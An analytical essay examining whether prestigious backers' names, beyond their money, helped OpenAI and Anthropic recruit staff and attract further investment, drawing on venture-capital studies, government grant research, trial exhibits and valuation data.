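Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* describes a startup that turned down a $20 million valuation and accepted one of $12.5 million. The lower offer came from an investor with 33 previous deals in software services, and the higher one from an investor with nine. If the startup were raising $5 million, the new investor would get 20% of the company (5/25) at the higher valuation and about 29% (5/17.5) at the lower one. The existing owners would keep 71% instead of 80%, so they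 would benefit financially only if the chosen investor made the company at least 12% more valuable.

A more typical discount would have cost the existing owners much less. If the lower offer had been $17.2 million, or 14% below the higher one, they would have kept about 77.5% of the company. The better investor would then have had to raise the company's value by only a little over 3% to make up the difference. So Hsu's discounts show that founders expected some benefit from a reputable investor, but not necessarily a large one.

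It is also unclear how much of that benefit founders expected to come from the investor's name. Investors who have made many deals also have more contacts and more practice at helping startups. Founders were more likely to accept offers from investors whose contacts they rated highly, which suggests that they valued practical help, but Hsu could not separate the effect of that help from the effect of the name. He also relied on founders' memories, and most of the funding rounds were during the internet boom, when investors were competing hard for startups.

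Hsu's data also show how simpler studies can mislead. When he ignored the rejected offers and compared startups using only the offers they accepted, reputable investors appeared to pay higher prices than others, most likely because they had backed more valuable companies. This selection effect reversed the result, so a researcher without the rejected offers could have concluded that founders don't accept lower prices to get a reputable investor.

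### Do government grants work through approval or money?

Government research grants also help separate the effect of a backer's approval from that of its practical help. The United States' Small Business Innovation Research programme gives money to small technology companies without taking shares in them, and Department of Energy officials do not monitor how companies spend their first grant. If a grant helps a company attract investors, the reason is probably the money or the approval that comes with it.

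In an early study, the economist Josh Lerner found that winners from the programme's first years grew more than similar companies, as Howell (2014) reports in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada* adds that the growth came from the combination of grants and available venture capital, not from the grants alone.

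That is what we would expect if the grants worked by certifying companies, because official approval is most useful when there are investors to impress. But we would also expect it if the grants worked by paying for prototypes, because companies need investors to show them to. Officials may also have seen promise in the winners that the data did not capture, even though the winners resembled the other companies on paper. Howell notes that another economist, Wallsten, used data from the same period and found that the grants had displaced private funding.

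Howell's own study deals with selection more convincingly. Department of Energy officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office then decides how many grants to give. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be very similar, so Howell could estimate the grant's effect by comparing them.

A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Howell then asked whether the government's approval was the reason more venture capitalists invested.

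Investors can see who won a grant but not how officials ranked the applicants, and Howell used this difference in her test. Once she accounted for who had won, companies ranked near the top did no better than those near the bottom, even among the losers. This suggests that officials were not good at spotting promising companies, so a rational investor should have learned nothing about a company's quality from its winning a grant.

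Howell also considered whether companies became more attractive because they had more cash. If so, the second grant of $1 million that winners could later apply for should also have attracted investors, but it had little or no effect on venture funding. Her estimates for the second grant were imprecise, and many companies that had already found investors did not apply for it.

Howell concluded that the first grant helped mainly by paying for early work that showed investors the technology could succeed. Oscilla Power, which makes devices that generate electricity from waves, won a grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the testing the grant paid for had helped, and he did not think investors had treated the grant as a mark of quality. Nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists Howell interviewed agreed with him. In the published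 version, *Financing Innovation* (2017), she again judges that certification probably does not explain the effect.

The test shows that investors had no good reason to treat the grant as a sign of quality, but some may have done so anyway, and Howell did not rule out certification. Santoleri notes in *The effects of R&D grants* that it is hard to separate the effect of approval from the effect of money, and that researchers lack direct causal evidence on certification by grants.

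Howell's results also weaken one argument for certification, which is that prestigious partners mattered most for young biotechnology companies and the badge mattered most for early-stage startups. The grants too helped the youngest companies most. If they did so by paying for prototypes, a larger effect on young companies is not by itself evidence that a backer's name helps. The badge experiment is stronger evidence because the badge gave the startups no money.

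The grants bear on the replaceability defence because they show that a backer's name is not always what attracts further investors. If a lab uses an investor's money to build a model that impresses others, the same sum from an unknown fund could have paid for the same model. The first investor would then have made a difference only if nobody else had offered the money in time. But the results are weaker evidence about prestigious investors, because others may have better reason to follow a venture firm with a long record of successes than to follow officials whose rankings did not predict success.

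Cohen (2026), in *America's Seed Fund*, says the evidence suggests that projects with Department of Energy grants can also stimulate innovation at other companies. Howell was more cautious in 2014, because the first grants had no effect on how often later patents cited the winners' patents. Any such benefit comes at least partly from the research the grants paid for, which a less prestigious funder could also have paid for.

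### From small startups to frontier labs

These studies covered much smaller companies than today's frontier labs. In the job-seeker experiment, 77% of the startups had 50 or fewer employees. So the results are most relevant to a lab's first years, when a famous investor could plausibly attract many more applicants.

We can infer very little from the 67% increase about a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The badge had a much smaller effect on startups past their Series B round, and even those were young companies compared with such a lab. Most people who apply to a well-known lab have probably heard of it and used its products. The lab may also have plenty of applicants, and in the earlier example, a startup with 400 applicants would almost certainly fill its vacancy without an investor's name. Competing for a handful of leading researchers is harder, but they often know people who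 work at the lab and can ask them about it.

The email experiment lends some support to Tallinn's claim that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If investors respond mainly to the founding team, founders who have already built advanced AI systems elsewhere should attract interest regardless of who else has invested. However, the investors in that experiment were mostly experienced backers of very young companies. A pension fund considering buying shares in a frontier lab may know a lot about finance but very little about AI, so on technical questions it may behave more like the beginners, who paid attention to a startup's existing investors.

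The studies also cover only certain kinds of reputation. The venture firms on AngelList's list were known for backing companies like Amazon and Facebook, and Hsu measured reputation by counting deals. We cannot infer from either study how a researcher worried about AI would respond to a safety-minded philanthropist, or how an official would respond to a sovereign wealth fund. Bernstein and colleagues think it plausible that investors' names also attract customers and suppliers, but they tested only job seekers.

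The badge experiment also doesn't show what would have happened if one famous firm had replaced another. It compared telling job seekers that a startup had a top investor with telling them nothing about the investor's quality. Startups backed by Accel and by Greylock both carried the "Same Investor as Facebook" badge, so if Accel had turned down a startup and Greylock had backed it instead, job seekers would have seen the same badge, though some might have responded differently to the firm's name.

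## What did early backers' names do for OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic were once about the size of the startups on AngelList. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016, according to a tax return in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of trial exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. If backers' names helped either lab recruit, they probably helped most in those first years. Emails, tax returns and participants' recollections are fairly good evidence of what founders and backers expected a famous name to do, but much weaker evidence of what it achieved.

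### OpenAI's $1 billion announcement

In 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, was trying to persuade Musk to help him create an AI lab. That June, before the lab had a name or any staff, he asked whether Musk would take part in its work as well as its governance. He added that even if Musk had no time for this, his public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting".

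Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk told them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, which were spending far more. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. A few days before OpenAI launched with that figure that December, Musk reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent".

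Much less money arrived. OpenAI says its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of very roughly $135 million. At the trial, Musk told OpenAI's lawyer that he had contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

The founders' budget was also far smaller than the announced $1 billion implied. In emails that began in February 2016, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. The total, $105 million, was almost exactly what Altman and Brockman had planned to raise before Musk intervened. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, although some early donations went through another nonprofit first.

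The announced $1 billion commitment would have reassured a researcher who was thinking of leaving Google in early 2016 more than a yearly budget of $13 million, provided that people believed it. Musk made it more believable because he was one of the few people who could plausibly promise to make up any shortfall. An unknown donor could have given the same $38 million without making the $1 billion figure believable.

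It is harder to show that the figure brought anyone to OpenAI, because the founding team had agreed to join before it was public. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever, a prominent researcher at Google, had given a solid yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The press coverage cannot have recruited the founding researchers, though they may have known about the pledges in advance.

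Musk's personal involvement may have mattered more to OpenAI's early recruits than the announcement. He testified that he "recruited the key people", including Sutskever, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His offer to phone people is consistent with this, but he was describing his own importance in a lawsuit he had brought. A phone call from Musk also differs from his name on a list of donors because he could answer questions and make promises.

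Pay cannot fully explain why the founding researchers joined. OpenAI first offered them $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. Brockman noted in February 2016 that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. That researcher probably gave up a lot of money, even with the Y Combinator stock that came with his OpenAI salary.

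Musk's name may have helped draw researchers to OpenAI, but they may also have thought that joining was right. Altman reported on launch day that the team felt DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. Researchers may have wanted to work with Sutskever, or liked OpenAI's promise to publish its research, which Sutskever called the right strategy for recruitment, at least in the short term. Any of these other reasons could have drawn the same people to a lab with less famous donors, if that lab had been able to pay them.

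Musk expected the launch to help OpenAI only briefly. In February 2016 he told his co-founders that the lab had to achieve something significant within six to nine months to show that "we are for real".

The backers' standing may have helped with suppliers too. When Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, Huang promised it one of the first. In September 2016 Microsoft proposed to sell OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount larger than everything Musk gave OpenAI. Microsoft's draft terms required joint publicity, which suggests that it wanted people to associate it with OpenAI. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft agreed to drop the publicity. OpenAI's reputation presumably came partly from Musk and the other founders, but Microsoft also wanted OpenAI to try out its software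 under the draft terms, so the discount had an ordinary commercial purpose too.

Being listed as an OpenAI backer was weak evidence that a person would pay. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation in which Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that some "names on the website" had contributed nothing. Brockman himself had pledged $100,000 in 2015 to help attract other donors. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reports that he admitted at the trial that he never gave it.

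Musk's money proved replaceable at short notice. He stopped his quarterly $5 million donations to OpenAI in August 2017, during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then paid for salaries and operations. This supports the replaceability defence for money, but less so for names, because Hoffman was also a famous technology investor.

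A backer who attracts researchers to a lab can also hire them away. In June 2017 Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to work at Tesla. In January 2018, a month before he left the board, Musk warned his co-founders that he would "publicly reduce" his association with the lab unless they fixed its problems. He evidently thought his public association was worth something to them.

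At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, Musk said he had contributed his reputation and ideas as well as money, and that without him OpenAI "would not exist". The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about OpenAI's shift from its original nonprofit model, so we can't infer from the verdict how much his reputation had helped.

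### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant

In 2017 OpenAI gained a backer with a different kind of reputation. Open Philanthropy (2017), a large American grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, said it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from this partnership "rather than simply from contributing funding".

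In 2017, many AI researchers regarded worries about the risks of advanced AI as eccentric. Open Philanthropy hoped that close involvement with OpenAI, a leading lab, would raise the profile and legitimacy of work on these risks and give safety researchers better careers. Its published case for its grant to OpenAI did not discuss how funding from an organization known for its concern about AI could also make the lab look safer.

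The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought this opposite effect was the point of the deal. Others had called the board seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced. Hoffman replied that if the money was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else. He concluded that Open Philanthropy was endorsing OpenAI as a safety project, and that the two organisations were engaged in "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so it also made the other grantees look less important.

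This argument depends on the $1 billion, most of which OpenAI never received. OpenAI's revenue in 2017 was about $33 million, so a grant of $10 million a year equaled about 30% of it. If Open Philanthropy paid the whole $30 million, it may have supplied up to a third of the money OpenAI says it raised from donors other than Musk. Musk's $1 billion figure had made the lab look less hopeless to recruits, but it also seems to have made Open Philanthropy's substantial grant look like a token.

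A commenter on the post raised this possibility at the time, noting that pledged money might not be in OpenAI's bank account. Hoffman answered that the grant was a bad idea either way. If the sum was large for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was substantially expanding an organisation that he believed was making AI more dangerous. The tax returns suggest that the sum was large for OpenAI. This weakens his evidence that OpenAI mainly wanted approval, but strengthens the more ordinary objection that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI development.

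Open Philanthropy's account of how the grant came about is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI was trading a board seat for an endorsement. OpenAI first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the partnership. The account might omit such a motive, though, because OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication and people seldom admit in writing that they want a respected organisation's approval.

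The grant could have worked as an endorsement whether or not OpenAI wanted one. Other commenters doubted this. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and was getting all the talent it wanted, and another could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman said he was more worried about people who would arrive a year later, knowing little about the debate. They would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as approval. If other safety groups that relied on Open Philanthropy's money also kept quiet about OpenAI's faults, newcomers would mistake one funder's judgement for a consensus, although, as in an information cascade, the many apparent supporters would provide little more evidence than one.

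Open Philanthropy's grant was poor evidence that OpenAI was already careful, because the funder made it partly to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI "appears to be a significant positive force" for reducing risks, so it did not claim to know the answer in 2017.

Karnofsky's personal connections make the grant even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with him. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He probably learned things about OpenAI from living with them that an ordinary funder would not know, but he also had personal reasons to think well of the lab. An outsider would have to judge how much of his confidence came from better information and how much from personal ties.

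The argument resumed in 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. In an online discussion among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, many of whom worry about AI), one participant argued that the main possible harm of the $30 million grant was "implicit endorsement", which might have led effective altruists to work at OpenAI. He thought their work there mattered far more than the money, and guessed that people with their motives had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. He still thought their presence was probably good on balance, because they gained influence and worked on safety.

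Someone else replied that he was neglecting the money, and that if the grant had sped up the race to build AI even slightly, the harm might outweigh any improvement in OpenAI's attitude to safety. He answered that the money's effect on the speed of AI was tiny compared with the effect of the people.

However, he also said that the grant had not caused most of these people to work at OpenAI. If effective altruists at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by one year, and 5% of this was due to people who would not have been there without the grant, the grant's share would be about 18 days. At 50%, it would be six months. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence about the percentage, so people who agreed about everything else could have disagreed greatly about the grant.

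In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky defended his decision without claiming that it had clearly worked. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had been a negative force. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions rather than to boost the lab. His answer did not address whether the grant had helped OpenAI recruit.

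We can't tell from public documents how much influence Karnofsky had either. A trial exhibit from September 2017 contains a third-hand report that he disliked OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit and might have offered it more money to remain a nonprofit. In March 2019, while the three-year grant was still running, OpenAI announced a new structure that allowed investors limited profits. People who had taken the grant as approval of a nonprofit research lab could now take it as approval of an organisation raising money from investors.

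### Anthropic's first funding round

When Jaan Tallinn heard that Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic, he contacted Dario immediately. Tallinn led the company's $124 million Series A round in 2021, according to Semafor. He described his general approach as wanting "to displace money that doesn't care". By that reasoning, the fact that others would invest if he didn't is a reason for him to invest.

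Tallinn had doubts about the investment. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but that starting another lab was also "proliferation", because more competition could speed up AI development. He chose not to take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, says he turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. He explained in a 2025 online comment that he did not want to contribute to the risk of human extinction, or to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea and that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company. By his account, the round valued Anthropic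 at $1 billion, and when he wrote, the company was planning one at $170 billion, so declining had probably cost him a great deal of money.

Dai added that Anthropic had invited people from the communities concerned about AI risk to invest, "apparently to gain such implicit endorsements". He had considered whether the company instead wanted them to hold it to account, but thought the terms did not fit that aim. As he remembered the terms, small investors would put their money into a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that pools investments and holds the shares for them. Its manager, who was not known for being concerned about AI risk, would cast all the votes. Anthropic told him that this arrangement was common among startups. He thought that was true, but pointed out that a vehicle can also let each investor decide how to vote.

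If his memory is right, Anthropic was not offering these investors much control. But it could have invited them because it wanted patient shareholders. Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy. If he is right, they might well have approached wealthy people who shared their worries, and used an investment vehicle simply to avoid dealing with dozens of small shareholders. They would then have sent the same invitations even if nobody outside the company ever learned who had accepted.

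Most of this rests on what people remember. In the same discussion, someone asked Dai for evidence that he had declined because of the risks rather than because he expected a poor return. He pointed to a comment he had written in 2023, about two years after the round. He said he had not spoken earlier because his view of Dario Amodei came from a private document, and he thought it bad manners to discuss it in public. His explanation is reasonable, but the public has seen neither the invitation nor any internal message in which Anthropic's founders discussed the value of endorsements. For OpenAI, by contrast, we have the email in which Altman asked for Musk's public support.

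Dai's silence also matters because potential recruits in 2021 could learn who had invested but not who had been asked and refused. Suppose Anthropic invited ten people known for their concern about AI, and five accepted while five declined because they distrusted its plans. Recruits would hear of five endorsements and no objections. A recruit who knew about all ten decisions might conclude that informed people were evenly divided.

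Another participant in the discussion made a much stronger claim than Dai's. He wrote that most of Anthropic's early talent worked there because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it, and that a very large part of the company's value therefore depended on that endorsement. He was replying to a suggestion that Dai could have invested while publicly denying that he approved. He also thought early investors had been much harder to replace than later ones.

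Tallinn thinks Anthropic could have raised as much money without him, but he is less sure about its hiring. He finds it plausible that pointing to investors who shared recruits' concerns helped Anthropic hire early staff, but says this is "unclear to me". He also says that the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate at the time, and that he discussed it around then with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent critics of AI development. It is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

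The most prominent investor in the round argues that he was replaceable. He is confident of this about his money but not very confident about his effect on recruitment. His doubt about recruitment is informative because he has a reason to play down any harm his investment did. But he did not do Anthropic's hiring and, as far as we know, neither did the commenter who thinks endorsements brought in most of the early staff.

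It is also unclear whose endorsement that commenter meant. Some safety-minded people invested in Anthropic, some joined it, and others, including the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recommended jobs there. A respected colleague who had quit OpenAI to join may have impressed a recruit more than any investor did. If the first few employees brought in the next few, the endorsement could have been very important even if the investors' part in it was small.

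Many early recruits may also have known more about the founders than the investors did. A researcher who had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI had seen how he treated safety problems, and so needed an investor's judgement less. An investor's name is more likely to have influenced people who had never met the founders, such as an engineer who knew that Tallinn took the risks of AI seriously.

One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has written publicly that he did so because he thought it was "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity". Before joining, he wrote down commitments about what would make him quit. He did not mention the investors, but that is weak evidence against the endorsement theory, because he was responding to an essay that criticised Anthropic, not setting out to explain how he had chosen his job. His good opinion of the company may also have come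 partly from people who had backed it.

This last possibility makes it hard to settle the dispute by looking at who joined. The investors and many of the recruits belonged to the same circles and read the same arguments. If Tallinn and a researcher both trusted the founders because they had known them for years, the researcher would have joined no matter who led the round. Safety-minded staff would then have joined a company with safety-minded investors even if the investors' names had persuaded nobody.

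### What hiring evidence would settle the question?

The best evidence would be a list of everyone each lab offered a job in its first two years, including those who refused. It would show when the lab made each offer, what the person earned elsewhere, which rival offers they had, and when they first learned who the backers were. Staff lists are much easier to find, but they include only the people who accepted. Hsu avoided the same problem by asking startups about the investors they had turned down.

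Researchers could then compare candidates who decided before a backer's name was known with those who decided afterwards. For OpenAI, they could compare responses to offers made shortly before and after Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, especially among candidates who worried about AI risk. If the endorsement mattered, acceptances should have risen more in that group than among people who had never heard of Open Philanthropy. Researchers could also test the effect of losing a backer, since Musk left in February 2018. If his name had helped OpenAI recruit and keep people, more candidates should have refused offers or more staff should have resigned after he left. Musk also tried to move several people from OpenAI to Tesla at about that time, so researchers would have to separate those who followed him from those who lost confidence in the lab.

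The labs' messages to candidates would help too. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that he was using a standard recruiting email. If Anthropic's early recruiting emails regularly named Tallinn, its founders must have thought his name would persuade candidates. Candidates' replies would be more revealing, especially if some asked who the investors were before deciding.

Even complete records might not be conclusive, because the labs were so small. Suppose a lab made 20 offers before it announced its backers and 20 afterwards, and acceptances rose from 10 to 14. If the true acceptance rate was 60% throughout, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The AngelList experiment could detect the effect of an investor's name because it covered thousands of job seekers, and no lab has hired on that scale in its first year.

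Interviews could make up for some of this. An interviewer could ask early employees which job they would have taken if Anthropic had not existed, whom they consulted, and whether they would have joined if an ordinary venture capital firm had led the round. Answers to the first question would show whether the company had attracted people who would otherwise have avoided the work as too dangerous, or had only taken staff from other labs. People's memories of their motives are unreliable, particularly once they own valuable shares, so emails or diaries from the time would be better evidence. It would also help to interview people who refused offers, since they have less reason to defend the company.

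## Do famous backers and high valuations bring in more capital?

Newspapers usually report who invested in a funding round, how much and at what price, so it should be easier to see whether a famous backer attracts other investors than whether it attracts staff. Economists call it crowding-in when one party's contribution causes others to contribute more. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed up more and more well-known investors in 2025 and 2026 while their sales were growing extremely fast, and the investors may have been attracted by the sales.

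### How one round can feed the next

Suppose a lab has 100 million shares and wants to raise $100 million. A lead investor studies the company and agrees to pay $10 a share. The lab sells 10 million new shares to the lead and the investors who join it, so its post-money valuation is 110 million × $10 = $1.1 billion.

A year later the lab needs $250 million. A private company's shares have no public market price, so new investors tend to start from $10 and ask what has changed. If they agree to pay $25, the lab sells them 10 million shares, or 8.3% of the company. At $10 it would have had to sell 25 million shares, or 18.5%. At a higher price, the owners give up less of the company for the same money, so they are more willing to raise a large sum.

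The earlier investors can now report that their shares are worth 2.5 times what they paid, although they have sold none. A venture fund shows gains like these to pension funds and endowments when it asks them for more money, and it may put some of that money into the same lab. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) reports that the venture firm Spark Capital invested $75 million in Anthropic in 2023 and that its stake was worth $7 billion before the IPO. The article predicts that such windfalls will help pay for future AI investments. An investor with a paper gain also has a reason to want the next round to succeed at a higher price, whatever it thinks of the lab.

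The share price also affects pay. To give a recruit $500,000 in shares, the lab must hand over 50,000 shares at $10 each but only 20,000 at $25. Recruits who expect the price to keep rising may prefer these shares to a larger salary elsewhere. If they build a better product, the next investors have a good reason to pay more per share.

A respected lead investor matters most at the start of this process, when others have to decide whether to trust the $10 share price. The later steps work as long as people believe the price, whoever negotiated it. Those steps can also work in the opposite direction. If the next lead offers $8, the earlier investors must report losses, and an employee who accepted shares at $10 has lost a fifth of their value.

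### Why the headline number can be too high

The price new investors pay can be a poor guide to what the whole company is worth, because they often buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares held by founders and staff lack. Commonly, if someone buys the company cheaply, preferred shareholders have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

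Suppose investors pay $100 million for 10% of a startup, giving it a headline valuation of $1 billion. The startup is equally likely to end up worth $1.5 billion or $50 million. In the good case, the investors' 10% is worth $150 million. In the bad case, they take the whole $50 million because they are repaid before other shareholders. Their shares are worth $100 million on average, so they have paid a fair price. But the company is worth only $775 million on average. The headline valuation is 29% too high because it is calculated as if every share had the new investors' protection.

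In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Gornall and Strebulaev valued each class of shares separately at 135 American startups with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than twice as high. By those estimates, almost half of the startups were worth less than $1 billion. Some had promised recent investors a minimum return in an IPO or allowed them to block an IPO at a low price. A startup can therefore get a higher valuation by giving new investors more protection, and outsiders who see only the valuation may mistake it for greater investor confidence.

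We can't apply the 48% to frontier labs without knowing what rights their investors received. An IPO normally turns preferred shares into ordinary ones, so Anthropic's price after listing should be largely free of this distortion. Even then, the valuation depends on which shares one counts. Business Today reports that at $78 a share, the top of the range Anthropic first announced, the company would have been worth about $1 trillion counting only existing shares. Adding employee stock options, restricted shares and stock set aside for matching charitable donations brought the figure to $1.4 trillion.

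Headline figures can also include money that investors have not yet paid. The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose title uses Singapore dollars, covers OpenAI's March 2026 round, which raised US$122 billion at a valuation of US$852 billion. Amazon had agreed to invest US$50 billion of this, but US$35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. The valuation counts the full US$122 billion, including the US$35 billion that Amazon might never pay.

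### Anthropic's climb to $1.5 trillion

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold in 20 months. The table combines figures from Chong's *'IPO and beyond'*, UA.News' *GIC plans to retain Anthropic investment after IPO* and The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Part played by GIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | None |
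| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Joined |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Led with Coatue |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | One of several leads |
| November 2026 | $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale | About $1.5 trillion | Kept its stake |

Each valuation probably influenced the next negotiation but did not determine its result. In the weeks before the IPO, the valuation potential buyers were discussing fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion, yet Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares rose 17% on the first day, and CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) puts the company's value after that rise at just below $1.8 trillion. By 1 December it was worth about $1.4 trillion. Such large changes within a month suggest that investors were not simply adding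 something to the previous round's $965 billion.

Most of the famous financial investors also arrived late. Sequoia, an early investor in OpenAI, first invested in Anthropic at the start of 2026. GIC and the investment firm Iconiq first invested in 2025, when Anthropic was already valued at $183 billion. Menlo Ventures was one of the first venture firms to invest, in 2023, when Anthropic had little revenue. Its partner Venky Ganesan later called this "a lonely time" and said almost nobody wanted to join.

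Ganesan's account is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's claim that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. Ganesan has an interest in appearing far-sighted, and Anthropic did raise the money. But if he is right, a respected backer could have made more difference in 2023 than in any of the much larger rounds that followed.

Anthropic also kept raising money after the disgrace of a famous early backer, Sam Bankman-Fried. He co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Spark and others invested in Anthropic the following year, though his disgrace may have put some investors off.

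### GIC's offer of more than money

GIC's record shows that a lead investor may provide only a small share of the money. It invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds that raised $108 billion in total, or a little over 4%, despite being a lead in two of them. That share doesn't show whether GIC's approval of the price brought in the other 96%. If it did, GIC's influence was enormous, but if the others would have invested anyway, GIC was one large shareholder among many.

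When GIC first acted as a lead investor in Anthropic, in February 2026, outsiders already had plenty of evidence about the company. Its annualised revenue had reached $9 billion at the end of 2025. Chris Emanuel, who heads GIC's technology investments, said that Anthropic repeatedly stood out when the fund talked to customers, and other large investors could talk to customers too. GIC may still have reassured investors who knew less about AI, or helped to organise a round that needed many participants, but its involvement is unlikely to have revealed much that specialists could not find out themselves.

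Emanuel claimed that GIC offers something different. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he wrote that the partnership had grown "well beyond the cheque". According to Chong, he said that GIC had helped Anthropic with AI infrastructure through Theseus, introduced Anthropic's managers to senior business leaders and helped the company expand abroad. GIC had also invested in Ode, which helps businesses adopt Anthropic's technology. In August 2026, Anthropic partnered with GIC and Macquarie Asset Management to build data centres.

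An unknown fund with the same $4.5 billion might not have been able to give this practical help. GIC's contacts could bring Anthropic customers even if nobody outside the meeting knew GIC owned shares. But Emanuel was advertising his own fund, and did not say how many sales or how much computing power came from its help. Macquarie's involvement also suggests that GIC was not the only firm willing to finance data centres.

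His claim gives some support to the replaceability defence, because an investor has most reason to advertise its contacts when a lab can get money from many others. If Anthropic had been short of cash, GIC could have relied on the money it offered.

### Did investors follow the names or the revenue?

The simplest rival explanation for Anthropic's valuations is that customers were buying its products. Its annualised revenue grew about 81-fold, from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while its valuation grew 24-fold.

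In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at roughly 60 times its annualised revenue. The ratio was about 42 in February 2026, using revenue from two months earlier, and less than 19 at the IPO. The valuation therefore grew more slowly than revenue, whereas we would expect it to have grown faster if famous backers had been the main thing pushing it up.

This doesn't show that the names had no effect. Investors in early 2025 were paying for growth they expected, and such a ratio normally falls once the growth arrives. If investors' names had raised every price by 20%, the ratio would have fallen just as quickly, because both the first and last prices would have included the extra 20%.

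Anthropic's revenue gave investors a reason to pay more, but they still had to judge whether it would last. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its annual figure by scaling up 28 days of usage payments and a month of subscription payments. It had not earned $81 billion in any year. Selby, an investor quoted by Business Today, argued that more than 80% of its revenue was non-recurring and that customers could move to a rival with a better model. He thought a trillion-dollar valuation far-fetched.

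The effect of a famous backer's name is hard to separate from the effect of revenue, because money raised in one year helps to produce the next year's sales. A lab uses a funding round to buy computing power, trains a better model with it and then sells access to the model. If GIC's name had made the September 2025 round larger, it would also have added to revenue in 2026. A researcher who compared only labs with the same revenue would miss that part of the name's effect.

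A record of each investor's decisions would help more than another comparison of valuations. It could show how much an investor offered before learning who would lead the round, and whether the investor changed the offer afterwards. Revenue hardly changes in a few days, so it would not explain a revised offer.

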